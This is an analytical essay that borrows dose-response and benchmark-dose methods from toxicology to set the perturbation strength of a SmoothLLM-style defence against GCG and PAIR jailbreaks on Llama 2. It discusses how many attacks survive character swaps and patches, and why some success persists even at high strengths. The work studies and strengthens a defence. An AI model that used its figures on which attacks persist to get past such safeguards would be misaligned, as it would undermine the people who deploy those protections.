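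Finney also objects to treating C as exactly known. In a 1940 test of two derris roots, a source of insecticide, on grain beetles, 21 of 129 untreated insects were affected. The original analysis put the difference in log potency between the roots at −0.248, with a standard error of 0.042. Finney estimated the background rate and the dose-response curves together and got −0.242, with a standard error of 0.052. The estimate hardly changed, but the original analysis had overstated its precision. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is estimating the initial success rate as part of the fit instead of first dividing every result by the measured ASR(0). An experimenter who divides first should choose a curve that starts at 100%, because the probit and logit curves in k already allow for initial failures.

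False positives from the judge have the opposite effect, adding successes that owe nothing to the attack. Let A be the share of attack prompts that work unperturbed and S(k) the share of those that survive strength k. With s and f again standing for the judge's true and false positive rates,

measured ASR(k) = f + (s − f) × A × S(k)

If S(k) is a pure exponential, this has the same form that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted, with c equal to f. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether their swap floor of 1.3% comes from a judge that wrongly flags 1.3% of failures, with no resistant attacks, or from a perfect judge and a resistant 4% of the attacks that initially worked.

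Part of the floor may also come from the request itself, because some models occasionally answer a harmful request even after its GCG suffix is broken. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to three models without any attack. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, keyword matching counted 30% of the requests as successful, a language model scoring the answers against written criteria counted 24%, and a trained classifier counted 4%. On Llama 2, all three methods counted none.

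Nguyen and colleagues then collected 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of the same requests. The language-model judge now found at least one success for half of the requests. If every request had the same chance of success per response, that chance would be about 0.7%; if the requests differ, the average must be higher. The 0.7% figure is more than half of the 1.3% swap floor on the same model. We can't subtract one from the other, though, because the two studies used different judges and perhaps different sampling settings. An experimenter could measure this background by running the bare requests with the same judge, perturbations and number of attempts.

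### Fitting the curve to counts

With only two points, algebra is enough to find the slopes. With more, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If r of n attacks survive at some strength and the curve gives each a survival probability π, the count follows a binomial distribution. Adding up the logarithms over all strengths gives

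ℓ = Σ [r·ln π + (n − r)·ln(1 − π)] + constant

For the logit model, ℓ is largest when the fitted number of survivors, Σ nπ, equals the observed number, Σ r, and Σ knπ equals Σ kr. A curve that passes through both points of the example meets both conditions. With more than two strengths there is usually no direct solution, so software starts with a rough curve, fits a weighted straight line to the transformed data, recalculates the weights from that line and repeats until the answer stops changing. Finney's readers did the same by hand, starting from a line drawn by eye.

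Transforming each measured rate and fitting a line by ordinary least squares doesn't work where no attacks survive, because the log odds are minus infinity. Early users of the method in psychology apparently ignored such points. R. A. Fisher dealt with them in "The case of zero survivors", an appendix to Bliss's 1935 paper. In a perturbation experiment these points belong to the tail, and leaving them out would make attacks look more persistent than they are. A result of 0 out of 500 contributes 500·ln(1 − π) to the log-likelihood, which is larger when the success rate π is lower but doesn't require π to be zero.

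Berkson (1955), in *Maximum Likelihood and Minimum X2 Estimates of the Logistic Function*, found that fitting the logistic curve by minimising chi-square gave less variable estimates than maximum likelihood in small samples, usually with slightly more bias. The choice of fitting method should matter little with hundreds of prompts at each perturbation strength.

In the example, the standard error is 0.07 for the logit slope of −0.55 and 0.04 for the probit slope of −0.32. Both standard errors assume that the prompts are independent and that each perturbation strength is tested on its own batch. If an experimenter uses the same prompts at every strength, which is the natural way to run the test, the counts are correlated and the usual formula does not apply. Resampling whole prompts, with each prompt's results kept together, would give a more reliable margin of error.

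### Checking the fit

The R² that Kumarappan and Mehrotra report has other weaknesses besides its insensitivity to the tail. It is calculated from average success rates, so it ignores how many prompts each average is based on. It also gives a gap of two percentage points between the fitted and observed rates the same weight at every success rate. With 500 prompts, that gap is less than one standard error when the true rate is 50%, but more than four when it is 1%.

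Adding a third invented batch to the example, in which all 200 attacks work unperturbed, shows how misleading this can be. The measured rates become 100%, 50% and 10%. A one-hit exponential that starts at 100%, fitted by maximum likelihood, gives 100%, 41% and 17%, yet its R² is 0.97.

The deviance gives a very different verdict. It measures how much less probable the observed counts are under the fitted curve than under a curve that passes through every point:

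D = 2·Σ [r·ln(r/(nπ)) + (n − r)·ln((n − r)/(n − nπ))]

For this fit, D is 14.1. The curve has to match the first point exactly, so only the other two can reveal a poor fit, and fitting one parameter leaves one degree of freedom. If the curve were correct, D would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so the one-hit model fits these counts badly.

The observed count is 2.7 standard errors above the fitted curve at k = 4 and 2.5 below it at k = 8, which is what we would expect if the data had a shoulder that the curve lacks. Overdispersion can also cause a high deviance, but then the residuals tend to scatter without a pattern. Finney warns that small expected counts can distort this kind of goodness-of-fit test, so it is least reliable in the tail.

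Adding parameters always improves the fit to some extent, so the Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes them. It equals 2m − 2ℓ, where m is the number of parameters and ℓ is the maximized log-likelihood, and lower values are better. Here the exponential with a shoulder passes through all three points with one extra parameter, so its AIC is about 12 lower than the plain exponential's.

*Storage Survival and Thermal Inactivation of Listeria monocytogenes* (Muñoz and Sabillón, 2026) compares log-linear, Weibull and biphasic curves fitted to data from heated, contaminated food powders. It treats AIC differences of less than 2 as unimportant. In one set of peanut butter samples, the log-linear curve had an R² of 0.90, but its AIC, corrected for small samples, was about 21 higher than the best curve's. In one set of egg powder samples, its R² was 0.96, but its AIC was still 8 higher than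 the best curve's.

Their results also show the risk of adding too many parameters. The biphasic curve ranked first in several conditions, but some confidence intervals for the share of heat-sensitive bacteria went below 0% or above 100%. Very different combinations of shares and death rates could produce nearly the same curve, so Muñoz and Sabillón avoided interpreting those parameters biologically and used the Weibull curve to compare conditions.

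Kumarappan and Mehrotra report no comparison with other curves. Their formula is a reasonable place to start for GCG, because it has a plausible mechanism and the published results show a rapid early fall with no sign of a shoulder. A Weibull curve with a floor would put it to a fairer test:

ASR(k) = a·exp(−(bk)^h) + c

Setting h to 1 recovers their formula, so an experimenter can fit both versions to the counts and check whether letting h vary lowers the AIC. A value above 1 would suggest a shoulder, which seems more likely for PAIR than for GCG. Bevilacqua and colleagues note that the Weibull curve's scale and shape parameters are strongly correlated, so a few perturbation strengths would not be enough to estimate b and h separately. The experiment would need closely spaced measurements at small k, where the shoulder would be, and enough at large k to locate the floor.

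## How would the benchmark dose method set a perturbation strength?

A fitted curve gives an attack success rate for every perturbation strength, but a defender has to pick one strength. Toxicologists have a similar problem when they set a safe exposure limit for a chemical, because they need a starting dose from animal data. They traditionally used the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm.

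*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written on behalf of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes the faults of the NOAEL. The NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested, and it makes no use of the shape of the curve. Real harm is harder to detect in small groups, so a small study tends to give a higher NOAEL and therefore a more permissive limit. For yes-or-no responses, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10%, so it is not a dose without effects.

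A defender would make much the same mistake by choosing the lowest strength at which no attack worked. The fitted swap curve for GCG on Llama 2 gives a success rate of 5.8% with five characters changed. If the defender tested 20 prompts at that strength, there would be a 30% chance that no attack would succeed, and the defender would then wrongly conclude that changing five characters was enough. With 500 independent prompts, this would practically never happen.

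In 1984, Crump proposed an alternative: choose the size of the effect first, then use the fitted curve to find the dose that produces it. That dose is the benchmark dose (BMD), and the chosen effect is the benchmark response (BMR). The BMD can fall between tested doses, and a small study gives it a wide margin of error instead of producing a reassuringly high dose.

EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now prefer the BMD to the NOAEL. But the UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recommends using the BMD alongside the NOAEL, which may be the only option when harm appears only at the highest dose.

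### Extra risk and the limits around the benchmark

For yes-or-no responses, EFSA prefers to define the BMR as extra risk. This is the increase in the response as a share of the subjects that would not have responded anyway. If π(d) is the probability of a response at dose d, then

extra risk = (π(d) − π(0)) / (1 − π(0))

Suppose 20% of untreated animals develop a tumour. An extra risk of 10% adds a tenth of the remaining 80%, so 28% of animals have tumours at the BMD. Additional risk, a simpler measure, is the percentage of treated animals with tumours minus the percentage of untreated animals with tumours. With an additional risk of 10%, 30% of animals would have tumours at the BMD.

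EFSA and the EPA use a default BMR of 10% for this kind of data. According to More and colleagues, 10% is about the smallest increase that most animal studies can detect, so finding the BMD requires little or no extrapolation beyond the data.

Toxicologists usually put a 90% interval around the estimated BMD. Its lower end is the BMDL and its upper end is the BMDU, with a 5% chance that the true value lies beyond each end. Regulators normally divide the BMDL by safety factors instead of extrapolating the curve to much smaller risks. They use the BMDU mainly to judge the estimate's precision, by calculating the ratio of the BMDU to the BMDL.

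### Why a defender needs the upper limit

EFSA's curves for yes-or-no data can only rise, so EFSA advises users to convert falling survival into rising mortality. Attack success must likewise be converted into attack failure. Extra risk then equals Abbott's correction, 1 − ASR(k)/ASR(0), so the benchmark strength is the perturbation strength that cuts attack success by a chosen proportion of its unperturbed rate.

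A larger perturbation gives more protection against the attack, so the cautious choice is the upper limit (BMDU). Regulators use the lower limit (BMDL) for poisons because a smaller dose is safer. Robey and colleagues make a similar point about their own guarantee, which requires a larger q when an attack can withstand more changes. A defender who used the BMDL from standard toxicology software would have a 95% chance of choosing a strength too weak to achieve the intended cut in jailbreak success.

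The lower limit is still useful because perturbation also harms ordinary users' prompts. A defender could fit a second curve to the share of correct answers lost, then look for a strength above the BMDU for attacks but below the BMDL for lost answers. Such a strength may not exist. Llama 2 already lost about 8% of its correct answers on PIQA under patch perturbation at q = 5%.

### Benchmark strengths for GCG on Llama 2

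Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted the formula a·e^(−bk) + c, which starts at a + c. To cut success by a proportion r, the curve has to fall to (1 − r)(a + c). Solving for k gives

k = (1/b) × ln[a / ((1 − r)(a + c) − c)]

The table applies this formula to their published values for GCG on Llama 2. The results are not in their paper.

| Cut in attack success | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 characters | 1.2 characters |
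| 50% | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 4.1 | 25.7 |
| 90% | 7.5 | None |
| 95% | 13.3 | None |

No patch strength achieves a 90% cut because the patch curve starts at 20.8% and levels off at 4.3%, while the target is 2.1%.

The toxicologists' default of 10% is not useful here because it corresponds to changing a third of a character, which is impossible. A defender also wants a large cut in jailbreak success, which puts the benchmark near the tail of the curve, where the estimate is least reliable. Regulators chose 10% partly to avoid this kind of problem.

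Kumarappan and Mehrotra give only point estimates for a, b and c, without margins of error, so we can't calculate a BMDU from the published values. A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty could matter. A single high-strength test of 500 prompts would place the swap floor only between about 0.6% and 2.9%. If the swap curve's starting rate and b stay fixed, the 90% benchmark is 6.7 characters at the low end of that range and 13.8 at the high end. The higher, more cautious benchmark is more than six characters above the point estimate, while the lower one is less than one character below it. If the floor were above 3.1%, no number of swaps would reach the benchmark.

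To find the BMDU properly, an experimenter could resample whole prompts many times and refit the curve each time. The BMDU is the strength at or below which 95% of the refitted estimates fall. If more than 5% of the refitted curves level off above the target, there is no upper limit, and the experiment cannot support any strength for that cut. The analysis also needs to account for the similarity between near-duplicate requests. Toxicologists face the same problem with pups from one litter, and More and colleagues warn that ignoring the resemblance makes the interval too narrow.

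The chosen strength also depends on the starting rate. Both curves start well below the 51% success rate that Robey and colleagues measured without perturbation. If attacks started there and the fitted curves were right from a few characters onward, a 90% cut would mean a success rate of 5.1%. Swaps would reach it at about 5.5 characters and patches at about 27, so the method would give a strength for patches, where there seemed to be none. Measuring unperturbed success directly, with the same prompts and judge, would settle the starting rate.

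Kumarappan and Mehrotra avoid the problem by choosing a target success rate instead of a proportional cut. For a target of 5%, they solve the swap formula, get 5.49 characters and round up to six. With the patch curve, the same target would require about 28 characters. A fixed success rate is closer to what a defender cares about, while a proportional cut makes it easier to compare attacks that start at different rates.

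A defender also has to convert k, the number of suffix characters changed, into q, the percentage of the whole prompt changed. The average Llama 2 prompt in the SmoothLLM experiments has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. For that prompt, the swap benchmark of 7.5 characters becomes 15 swaps, or a q of about 9%. Thirteen swaps would hit the suffix about 7.5 times on average, but two more are needed to compensate for the copies that receive far fewer hits, on which the attack succeeds more often.

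### Averaging over several curves

The benchmark also depends on which curve the experimenter fits. In the invented experiment where success was 50% at four characters and 10% at eight, the 90% benchmark falls between 8.0 and 8.3 characters for all five workable curves, so the choice of curve hardly matters. The 50% benchmark varies more, from 4.0 to 4.9 characters, because the cut is measured from the starting success rate, which differs between curves.

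The simplest approach is to use the curve that fits best. According to the Committee on Toxicity, the EPA still prefers this because the result is easier to interpret. However, this approach treats the chosen curve as certainly right, so the interval can be too narrow.

Model averaging keeps all the curves and gives more weight to those that fit better. In the older, frequentist version, each curve's weight is commonly proportional to e^(−AIC/2). A curve whose AIC is 2 higher than the best curve's gets 37% of the best curve's weight, and one whose AIC is 12 higher gets about 0.25%. The software finds the BMD from the weighted average of the curves. It then repeats the analysis on simulated data sets (the bootstrap) to find the BMDL and BMDU.

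Bayesian model averaging starts with a probability for each curve, normally the same for all, and a range of plausible values for each parameter. Fitting the data updates both. Each curve then gives a probability distribution for the BMD, and the software mixes these distributions, weighting each by its curve's updated probability. The BMDL and BMDU are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the mixture. EFSA recommended model averaging in 2017 and switched to the Bayesian version in 2022, partly because it can use results from earlier studies.

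### The dispute between EFSA and RIVM

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), whose PROAST software does frequentist averaging, objected to EFSA's new method and in 2023 asked for a formal procedure to deal with the disagreement. The minutes of a meeting that December (EFSA, 2023) record both sides' arguments.

Much of RIVM's case concerns continuous measurements such as organ weight. RIVM said that EFSA's curves mixed incompatible assumptions and that their parameters had different meanings in different curves. In one example, switching from centimetres to millimetres changed one curve's BMDs by up to a factor of 50, although the averaged result stayed essentially the same.

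RIVM's other objections would also apply to yes-or-no data. It found EFSA's advice on choosing prior distributions unclear. It also objected to using a NOAEL when the data are too weak for a BMDL, because such data are also too weak for a NOAEL, and the NOAEL hides the uncertainty. And it criticised EFSA for using significance tests between pairs of dose groups to judge whether a data set was good enough to model, since the BMD was meant to avoid relying on such tests.

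EFSA replied that it expresses all its curves in terms of the same natural quantities, such as the background response and the BMD, and that a more varied set of curves is more likely to include one close to the truth. It said that the pairwise tests only flag poor data and that the NOAEL is for special cases, such as a study with no response even at the highest dose. It also criticised PROAST, whose intervals missed the true BMD about 40% of the time in one of its simulations.

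RIVM had no objection to Bayesian methods as such, but the meeting did not resolve the disagreement. Slob, Bakker and colleagues (2025) later argued in *The use of canonical dose-response models for benchmark dose analysis* for a smaller set of curves that share four biologically meaningful parameters. Cortiñas Abrahantes, Solazzo and colleagues (2025) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, on behalf of members of EFSA's working group, that narrowing the set loses much of the benefit of averaging.

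The figures that most favour EFSA come from Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026), in *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*. They simulated 1,000 data sets based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and analysed them with both EFSA's Bayesian tool and PROAST. After they excluded 353 sets with no detectable dose effect, 83% of the Bayesian estimates met EFSA's accuracy criterion, a BMDU less than 50 times the BMDL, compared with 3% of the frequentist estimates.

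The criterion measures only the width of an interval, so an interval can meet it and still miss the true BMD. PROAST's intervals were much wider and contained the true BMD in 94% of runs, compared with 87% for the Bayesian intervals. The target for both was 90%. Most of the difference came from runs in which the true value fell below the lower limit. Based on the reported percentages, the true value was above the BMDU in about 3% of the Bayesian runs and 2% of the PROAST runs, so the limit that a defender needs was rarely too low with either method.

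The comparison is also weaker evidence for Bayesian statistics than the gap suggests. By default, PROAST requires the response to change by a certain minimum factor between zero dose and a very high dose, and the response in the bisphenol A data changed by less than that. When Aerts and colleagues removed this constraint and reanalysed the original data, PROAST's interval shrank from 0.9–333 to 2.5–37, which is proportionally narrower than the Bayesian interval of 6.3–148. Aerts was on EFSA's BMD working group, and two of the three coauthors work for EFSA.

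Another of their examples is closer to a perturbation experiment because it uses yes-or-no data, on malformations in rat litters. With only eight litters at each dose, PROAST's BMDL moved between almost zero and more than 0.25 as the number of simulated data sets changed, while its BMDU was fairly stable. The BMDU also differed between the two tools, at 0.62 in PROAST and 1.43 in the Bayesian tool. An experiment with hundreds of prompts should give more reliable bounds, except in the tail, where only a handful of attacks may succeed.

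A defender would need a stricter criterion than EFSA's. An interval from 3 to 140 characters would meet EFSA's criterion, even though 140 characters is most of an average prompt.

One disputed assumption, that the curve is unlikely to be infinitely steep at zero dose, looks particularly doubtful for prompts. Most of EFSA's curves raise the dose to a power, d, and are infinitely steep there when d is below 1. EFSA considers this biologically implausible, so its tool gives values of d below 1 a prior probability of only about 22%. In a perturbation experiment, the smallest possible dose is one character, so the slope just above zero has no practical meaning. A very steep early drop is also quite plausible, especially if GCG's success on Llama 2 really starts near 51%.

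### Curves that level off

EFSA's Bayesian tool poses a more serious problem for jailbreaks because all its curves for yes-or-no data have to approach a 100% response as the dose increases. Aerts and colleagues say the tool leaves out curves that level off below 100% because such curves are biologically implausible. PROAST includes some of them.

EFSA's assumption makes sense for a poison, since a large enough dose will presumably kill every animal. It fails for attacks whose success rate levels off above zero as the perturbation gets stronger. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's patch results, the share of failing prompts levels off at 95.7%, but every curve in EFSA's set rises to 100%. Averaging the curves would not help, because they all have this limitation.

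EFSA's tool might not reveal the problem. One of its curves is a Weibull curve with an adjustable starting rate, which EFSA calls "exponential". If that curve starts at 20.8%, like the fitted patch curve, and matches it at 10 and 20 characters, d must be about 0.69. The two curves then differ by at most 1.3 percentage points between 0 and 20 characters, which is less than one standard error with 500 prompts. The tool warns users when even the best curve fits badly, but a difference this small would probably not trigger the warning.

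Yet the Weibull curve reaches a 90% cut in jailbreak success at about 49 characters, while the curve with a floor never does. If the floor is real, a defender who chose 49 characters would face a success rate of 4.3% instead of the expected 2.1%.

EFSA's assumption may still be right at extreme strengths. If the patch floor comes from patches that miss the suffix, it should disappear once the patch is longer than the request, which means 73 characters in an average SmoothLLM prompt. A patch that wide would also destroy much of an ordinary user's prompt. At strengths a defender could use, success would still level off, so the fitted curve has to allow for it.

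If part of the floor comes from the judge's false positives, the experimenter could measure that error rate with fully scrambled prompts and include it in the curve, so that the benchmark is based on real successes.

For the rest of the floor, an experimenter could use PROAST's levelling curves or add similar ones to a Bayesian average. But data from low strengths provide little information about where a curve will level off. Aerts and colleagues describe the same problem with continuous measurements when a study stops before the response flattens, in which case the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A defender would therefore need to test strengths well beyond the expected benchmark and check whether the BMDU changes much under different priors for the floor.

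## What happened when toxicologists extrapolated fitted curves to very small risks?

The usual benchmark response of 10% is far larger than the risks that regulators want to prevent. A contaminant that gave cancer to one person in 10,000 would cause thousands of cases in a large country, but no ordinary animal study could detect a risk that small. From the 1960s, toxicologists tried to estimate such risks by extending fitted curves far below the doses they had tested.

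### A "virtually safe" dose

*"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (Mantel and Bryan, 1961) introduced the best-known early method. A report for the UK Food Standards Agency describes the method as an alternative to the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US law that banned food additives found to cause cancer in people or animals.

Mantel and Bryan argued that no experiment can prove a chemical absolutely safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because a risk that high would still have a 1% chance of producing no tumours. With 1,000 tumour-free mice, the limit is still 0.46%. They proposed aiming instead for "virtual safety", which they defined as a risk of 1 in 100 million. Demonstrating that directly with 99% assurance would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. They also thought that very large studies could fail to establish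 safety, because a few animals would almost certainly develop unusual illnesses by chance, and nobody could then rule out the chemical as the cause.

Their solution was to run an experiment of ordinary size and extrapolate from it by a fixed rule. For 100 tumour-free mice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the highest risk that is consistent with the result at 99% assurance, which is 4.5%.
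2. Find its position on the normal curve, which is 1.695 standard deviations below the mean. A risk of 1 in 100 million is 5.612 below, so the gap is 3.917.
3. Assume that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk down by one standard deviation, or one probit.
4. Divide the tested dose by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

With ten tumour-free mice, the divisor would be 190,000, and with 1,000 tumour-free mice it would be about 1,000. A manufacturer who tested more animals could therefore get a higher permitted dose, whereas testing more animals tends to lower the NOAEL. The method also works when some animals develop tumours. If 10 of the 100 mice had them, the divisor would be 55,000.

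Mantel and Bryan tried the method on methylcholanthrene, a potent carcinogen that earlier researchers had injected into mice at 12 doses. They calculated a "safe" dose of 0.00000009 milligrams per mouse, roughly a ten-thousandth of a dose at which none of 41 mice had developed a tumour. They accepted that this limit would make it impractical to use the chemical in any way that led people to swallow it.

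The slope in step 3 was the key assumption. Mantel and Bryan did not extend the fitted line at its own slope because the true curve might become shallower below the tested doses, and they saw no way to check. They also noted that laboratory mice are inbred and respond alike, which gives a steeper curve than a varied human population would. A slope of 1 probit per tenfold change in dose seemed cautious, since fast-acting poisons typically have slopes of 10 to 50 and antibiotics about 3. The true curve did not have to be a probit curve, as long as its average slope between the tested dose and the "safe" one was at least 1.

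Mantel and Bryan acknowledged that their slope of 1 was arbitrary, and the divisor is extremely sensitive to it. For 100 tumour-free mice, a slope of 2 would reduce the divisor from 8,300 to about 90, and a slope of one half would raise it to 68 million (both new figures were calculated for this report). An experiment at a single dose provides no evidence about which slope is right.

The statistician Kenny Crump, who later proposed the benchmark dose, also objected to the curve's shape. Crump explains in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (2018) that the Mantel–Bryan curve looks cautious on an ordinary graph but becomes "super flat" very close to zero dose, where the risk falls faster than any power of the dose. He knew of no biological mechanism that would produce such a curve. The table, calculated for this report, compares the Mantel–Bryan curve with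 a straight line to zero, starting from a dose with a 1% risk.

| Dose divided by | Risk with the Mantel–Bryan slope | Risk on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 100 | 7.6 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.05 in a million | 10 in a million |

To reach a risk of 1 in 100 million, the Mantel–Bryan rule divides the dose that gives a 1% risk by about 1,900, while a straight line divides it by a million. The rule is therefore much less cautious at the risk it was designed for. A 1975 revision, *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens*, better handled data from several doses and tumours that arise without the chemical, but kept the same slope and target risk. According to Crump, no regulatory agency ever seems to have used the method to assess a risk.

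### The multistage model and its upper bound

By the 1970s, many scientists thought that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer. If so, a chemical that causes mutations probably has no threshold dose below which it is harmless.

An older theory of cancer suggested a formula. Armitage and Doll, in *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (1954), had found that cancer death rates rise with roughly the sixth power of age. They could explain this if a cell had to go through a series of about seven changes before it became cancerous, although they did not claim to have proved that number. Later statisticians added the dose of a chemical to this theory and arrived at the multistage model:

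P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + … + q_k·d^k))

Here P(d) is the probability of a tumour at dose d, and none of the q values can be negative. The background risk depends only on q₀. If q₁ is the only other value above zero, the formula is the one-hit model.

At very small doses, d² and the higher powers are negligible, so the extra risk is close to q₁ × d. The estimate then depends almost entirely on q₁, which high-dose experiments measure poorly. Crump gives an example in which 5 of 50 untreated animals have tumours, and 4, 7 and 35 of 50 have them at doses of 25, 50 and 100. The best-fitting curve has q₁ and q₂ equal to zero, so the extra risk falls with the cube of the dose, and a tenfold cut in dose reduces it a thousandfold. But curves with a small positive q₁ fit the same data almost as well, and for those curves, at low enough doses, a tenfold cut reduces the extra risk only about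 tenfold.

The "linearized" multistage model deals with this by using the largest q₁ that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence. This gives an upper bound on the risk that is always a straight line at low doses.

The EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group at first drew a straight line by hand from the response at the lowest dose with a significant effect down to the response in untreated animals. It then tried the one-hit model, which often fitted the data badly. After meeting with several statisticians in February 1980, it adopted the linearized multistage model, which Crump had helped to develop.

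Even with the formula settled, the upper bound could depend heavily on how statisticians calculated it. *Estimating Upper Confidence Limits for Extra Risk in Quantal Multistage Models* (Bailer and Smith, 1994) compared two methods on tumours in female mice that had breathed butadiene, an industrial chemical. The usual likelihood method takes the largest risk that still fits the data acceptably, while the bootstrap uses simulated experiments. At 0.02 parts per million, both methods gave an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for lung tumours. For heart tumours, the likelihood method gave 14 in a million, about 2,700 times the bootstrap's 0.005 in a million.

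The heart tumours had appeared only at the higher concentrations, so the best estimate of q₁ was zero. The bootstrap limit fell with the square of the dose, which suggests that q₁ was also zero in nearly all the simulated experiments. The likelihood limit allowed for a positive q₁ that was still consistent with the mouse data. In simulations where Bailer and Smith knew the true risk, the likelihood limit was more reliable overall. However, they concluded that neither method was entirely satisfactory when the true curve bends sharply.

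### Is the risk proportional to the dose?

In *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment* (1976), Crump and three colleagues gave a justification beyond caution for extrapolating in a straight line. They showed that if a chemical adds to a process that is already causing cancer, then at small doses the extra risk is proportional to the dose under almost any model.

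An invented example shows why. Suppose that risk rises with the square of total exposure, and that everyone already has a background exposure of 10 units. The background risk is then 100 on an arbitrary scale. One more unit of exposure adds 21 to the risk, and a tenth of a unit adds about 2. Cutting the added dose tenfold therefore cuts the added risk roughly tenfold, whereas without the background exposure it would cut the risk a hundredfold. Crump and colleagues also found that, in multistage models, a straight line is quite accurate as long as the extra risk is smaller than the background risk. In the example, a straight line drawn from zero added dose to the dose that doubles the background risk would overstate the added risk of a tiny dose by only about a fifth.

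This argument can also apply to diseases other than cancer. In April 2007, the EPA and Johns Hopkins University brought 17 experts to Baltimore to discuss extrapolation to low doses. White, Cote and colleagues (2008) record in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* that almost all the experts favoured a straight line with no threshold for other diseases too, starting from a modelled estimate near the bottom of the observed data. They based this on additivity to background and on the variation between people. Each person may have a threshold, but if the thresholds differ widely, the curve for the whole population can rise smoothly from very low doses. They also pointed to large studies of people exposed to ozone, fine particles, lead, tobacco smoke and radiation that had found no evident threshold.

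A small minority at the workshop had reservations about making the straight line the default, because the body can reverse or repair some kinds of damage. Rhomberg (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, objected more strongly. Rhomberg argued that differences between people broaden the population's curve without making it straight. If many factors multiply together to determine sensitivity, the thresholds should follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed), and that curve is never a straight line. Rhomberg thought that the argument from additivity to background was circular, because it assumes an underlying process with no threshold. In the invented example, if the body could repair all the damage from up to 15 units of exposure, a person with a background of 10 could take in 5 more without harm. Most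 of the human studies had covered a narrow range of exposures and measured them roughly, which can make a curve with a threshold look straight.

In *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*, Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009) replied for the workshop's organisers that some statistical methods can detect a threshold even when exposure is poorly measured. They added that researchers had found no threshold for some pollutants that probably act through threshold mechanisms in the body. They also quoted an earlier judgement that low-dose linearity is "speculative" but reasonable for public health where no evidence contradicts it.

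Rhomberg seems right that variation between people is not enough to make the population's curve start as a straight line. The curve is the cumulative distribution of tolerances, so it starts straight only if some people's tolerances are practically zero, and a log-normal distribution has almost nobody there. Background exposure could bring some people to the edge of their threshold before they encounter the chemical, but this has to be established for each chemical and disease. The air pollution studies are good evidence about effects at the concentrations people actually breathe, but weaker evidence about a chemical whose only data come from animals at doses thousands of times higher. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) later called linear extrapolation "the exception, not the rule" for diseases other than cancer, in a longer paper on the subject.

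A straight line can also understate the risk, although both sides in this exchange were mainly concerned with whether it overstates it. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) gave mice single doses of DMBA, a carcinogen, and then treated some of them with a promoter, a substance that helps tumours to develop. In the promoted mice, a dose 30 times smaller had an effect only three times smaller, apparently because even the lowest dose nearly saturated the skin's response. A straight line to zero from the higher doses would have underestimated the risk from very low doses by a factor of ten or more. Such a line is a safe upper bound only if the true curve does not flatten out as the dose rises.

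### Why a good fit does not fix the tail

In the late 2000s, a committee of the US National Research Council returned to the idea of estimating small risks from a bell-shaped distribution. Its report, *Science and Decisions*, recommended the method for chemicals where individuals have thresholds and the population's response is not linear. Risk assessors would estimate the dose that affects half of all people and assume that sensitivity follows a log-normal distribution around it. They would estimate the spread from data on how people differ in, for example, their breathing rates and how quickly they clear a chemical from the body. They could then calculate the dose at which the risk would be 1 in 100,000.

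Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009) tested this on the committee's example, sodium azide, in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*. They replaced the log-normal distribution with a gamma distribution, another standard curve for positive quantities, chosen to agree closely with the log-normal over most of the observable range. At the dose where the log-normal curve gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma curve gives 1 in 100.

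The data offered no reason to prefer the log-normal. Crump and colleagues fitted three distributions to 198 data sets on how people's bodies absorb and remove chemicals and ranked the fits by AIC:

| Distribution | Data sets where it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Shifted log-gamma | 83 (42%) |
| Gamma | 77 (39%) |
| Log-normal | 38 (19%) |

These counts do not show that the gamma distribution is right either, because in most of the data sets the AIC differences were so small that the measurements could hardly distinguish between the three distributions. Even a better fit would not show which distribution is right at very small risks, since two distributions can be identical at every risk above 1% and completely different below it. Crump and colleagues describe one that matches the log-normal down to the dose with a 1% risk and then drops to zero at half that dose.

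Defenders of the log-normal also argued from the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal in fairly general conditions. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so if a person's sensitivity is the product of many independent factors, it should be approximately log-normal.

The normal approximation becomes accurate in the middle of the distribution long before it becomes accurate in the tails. For example, the chance of at least 13 heads in 20 coin tosses is 13.2%, and the approximation also gives 13.2%. The chance of 20 heads is about 1 in a million, but the approximation gives 11 in a million.

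Crump and colleagues found much larger errors when they multiplied skewed factors whose exact distribution they could calculate. In every case, the log-normal closely matched the true probabilities between 10% and 90%. But with ten factors of one type, the log-normal gave a risk of 1 in 100 million when the true risk was 1 in 100,000. With factors skewed in the other direction, it overestimated small risks. These cases favoured the log-normal, because all the factors were independent, had the same distribution and multiplied together. Crump and colleagues knew of no realistic biological model in which that happens.

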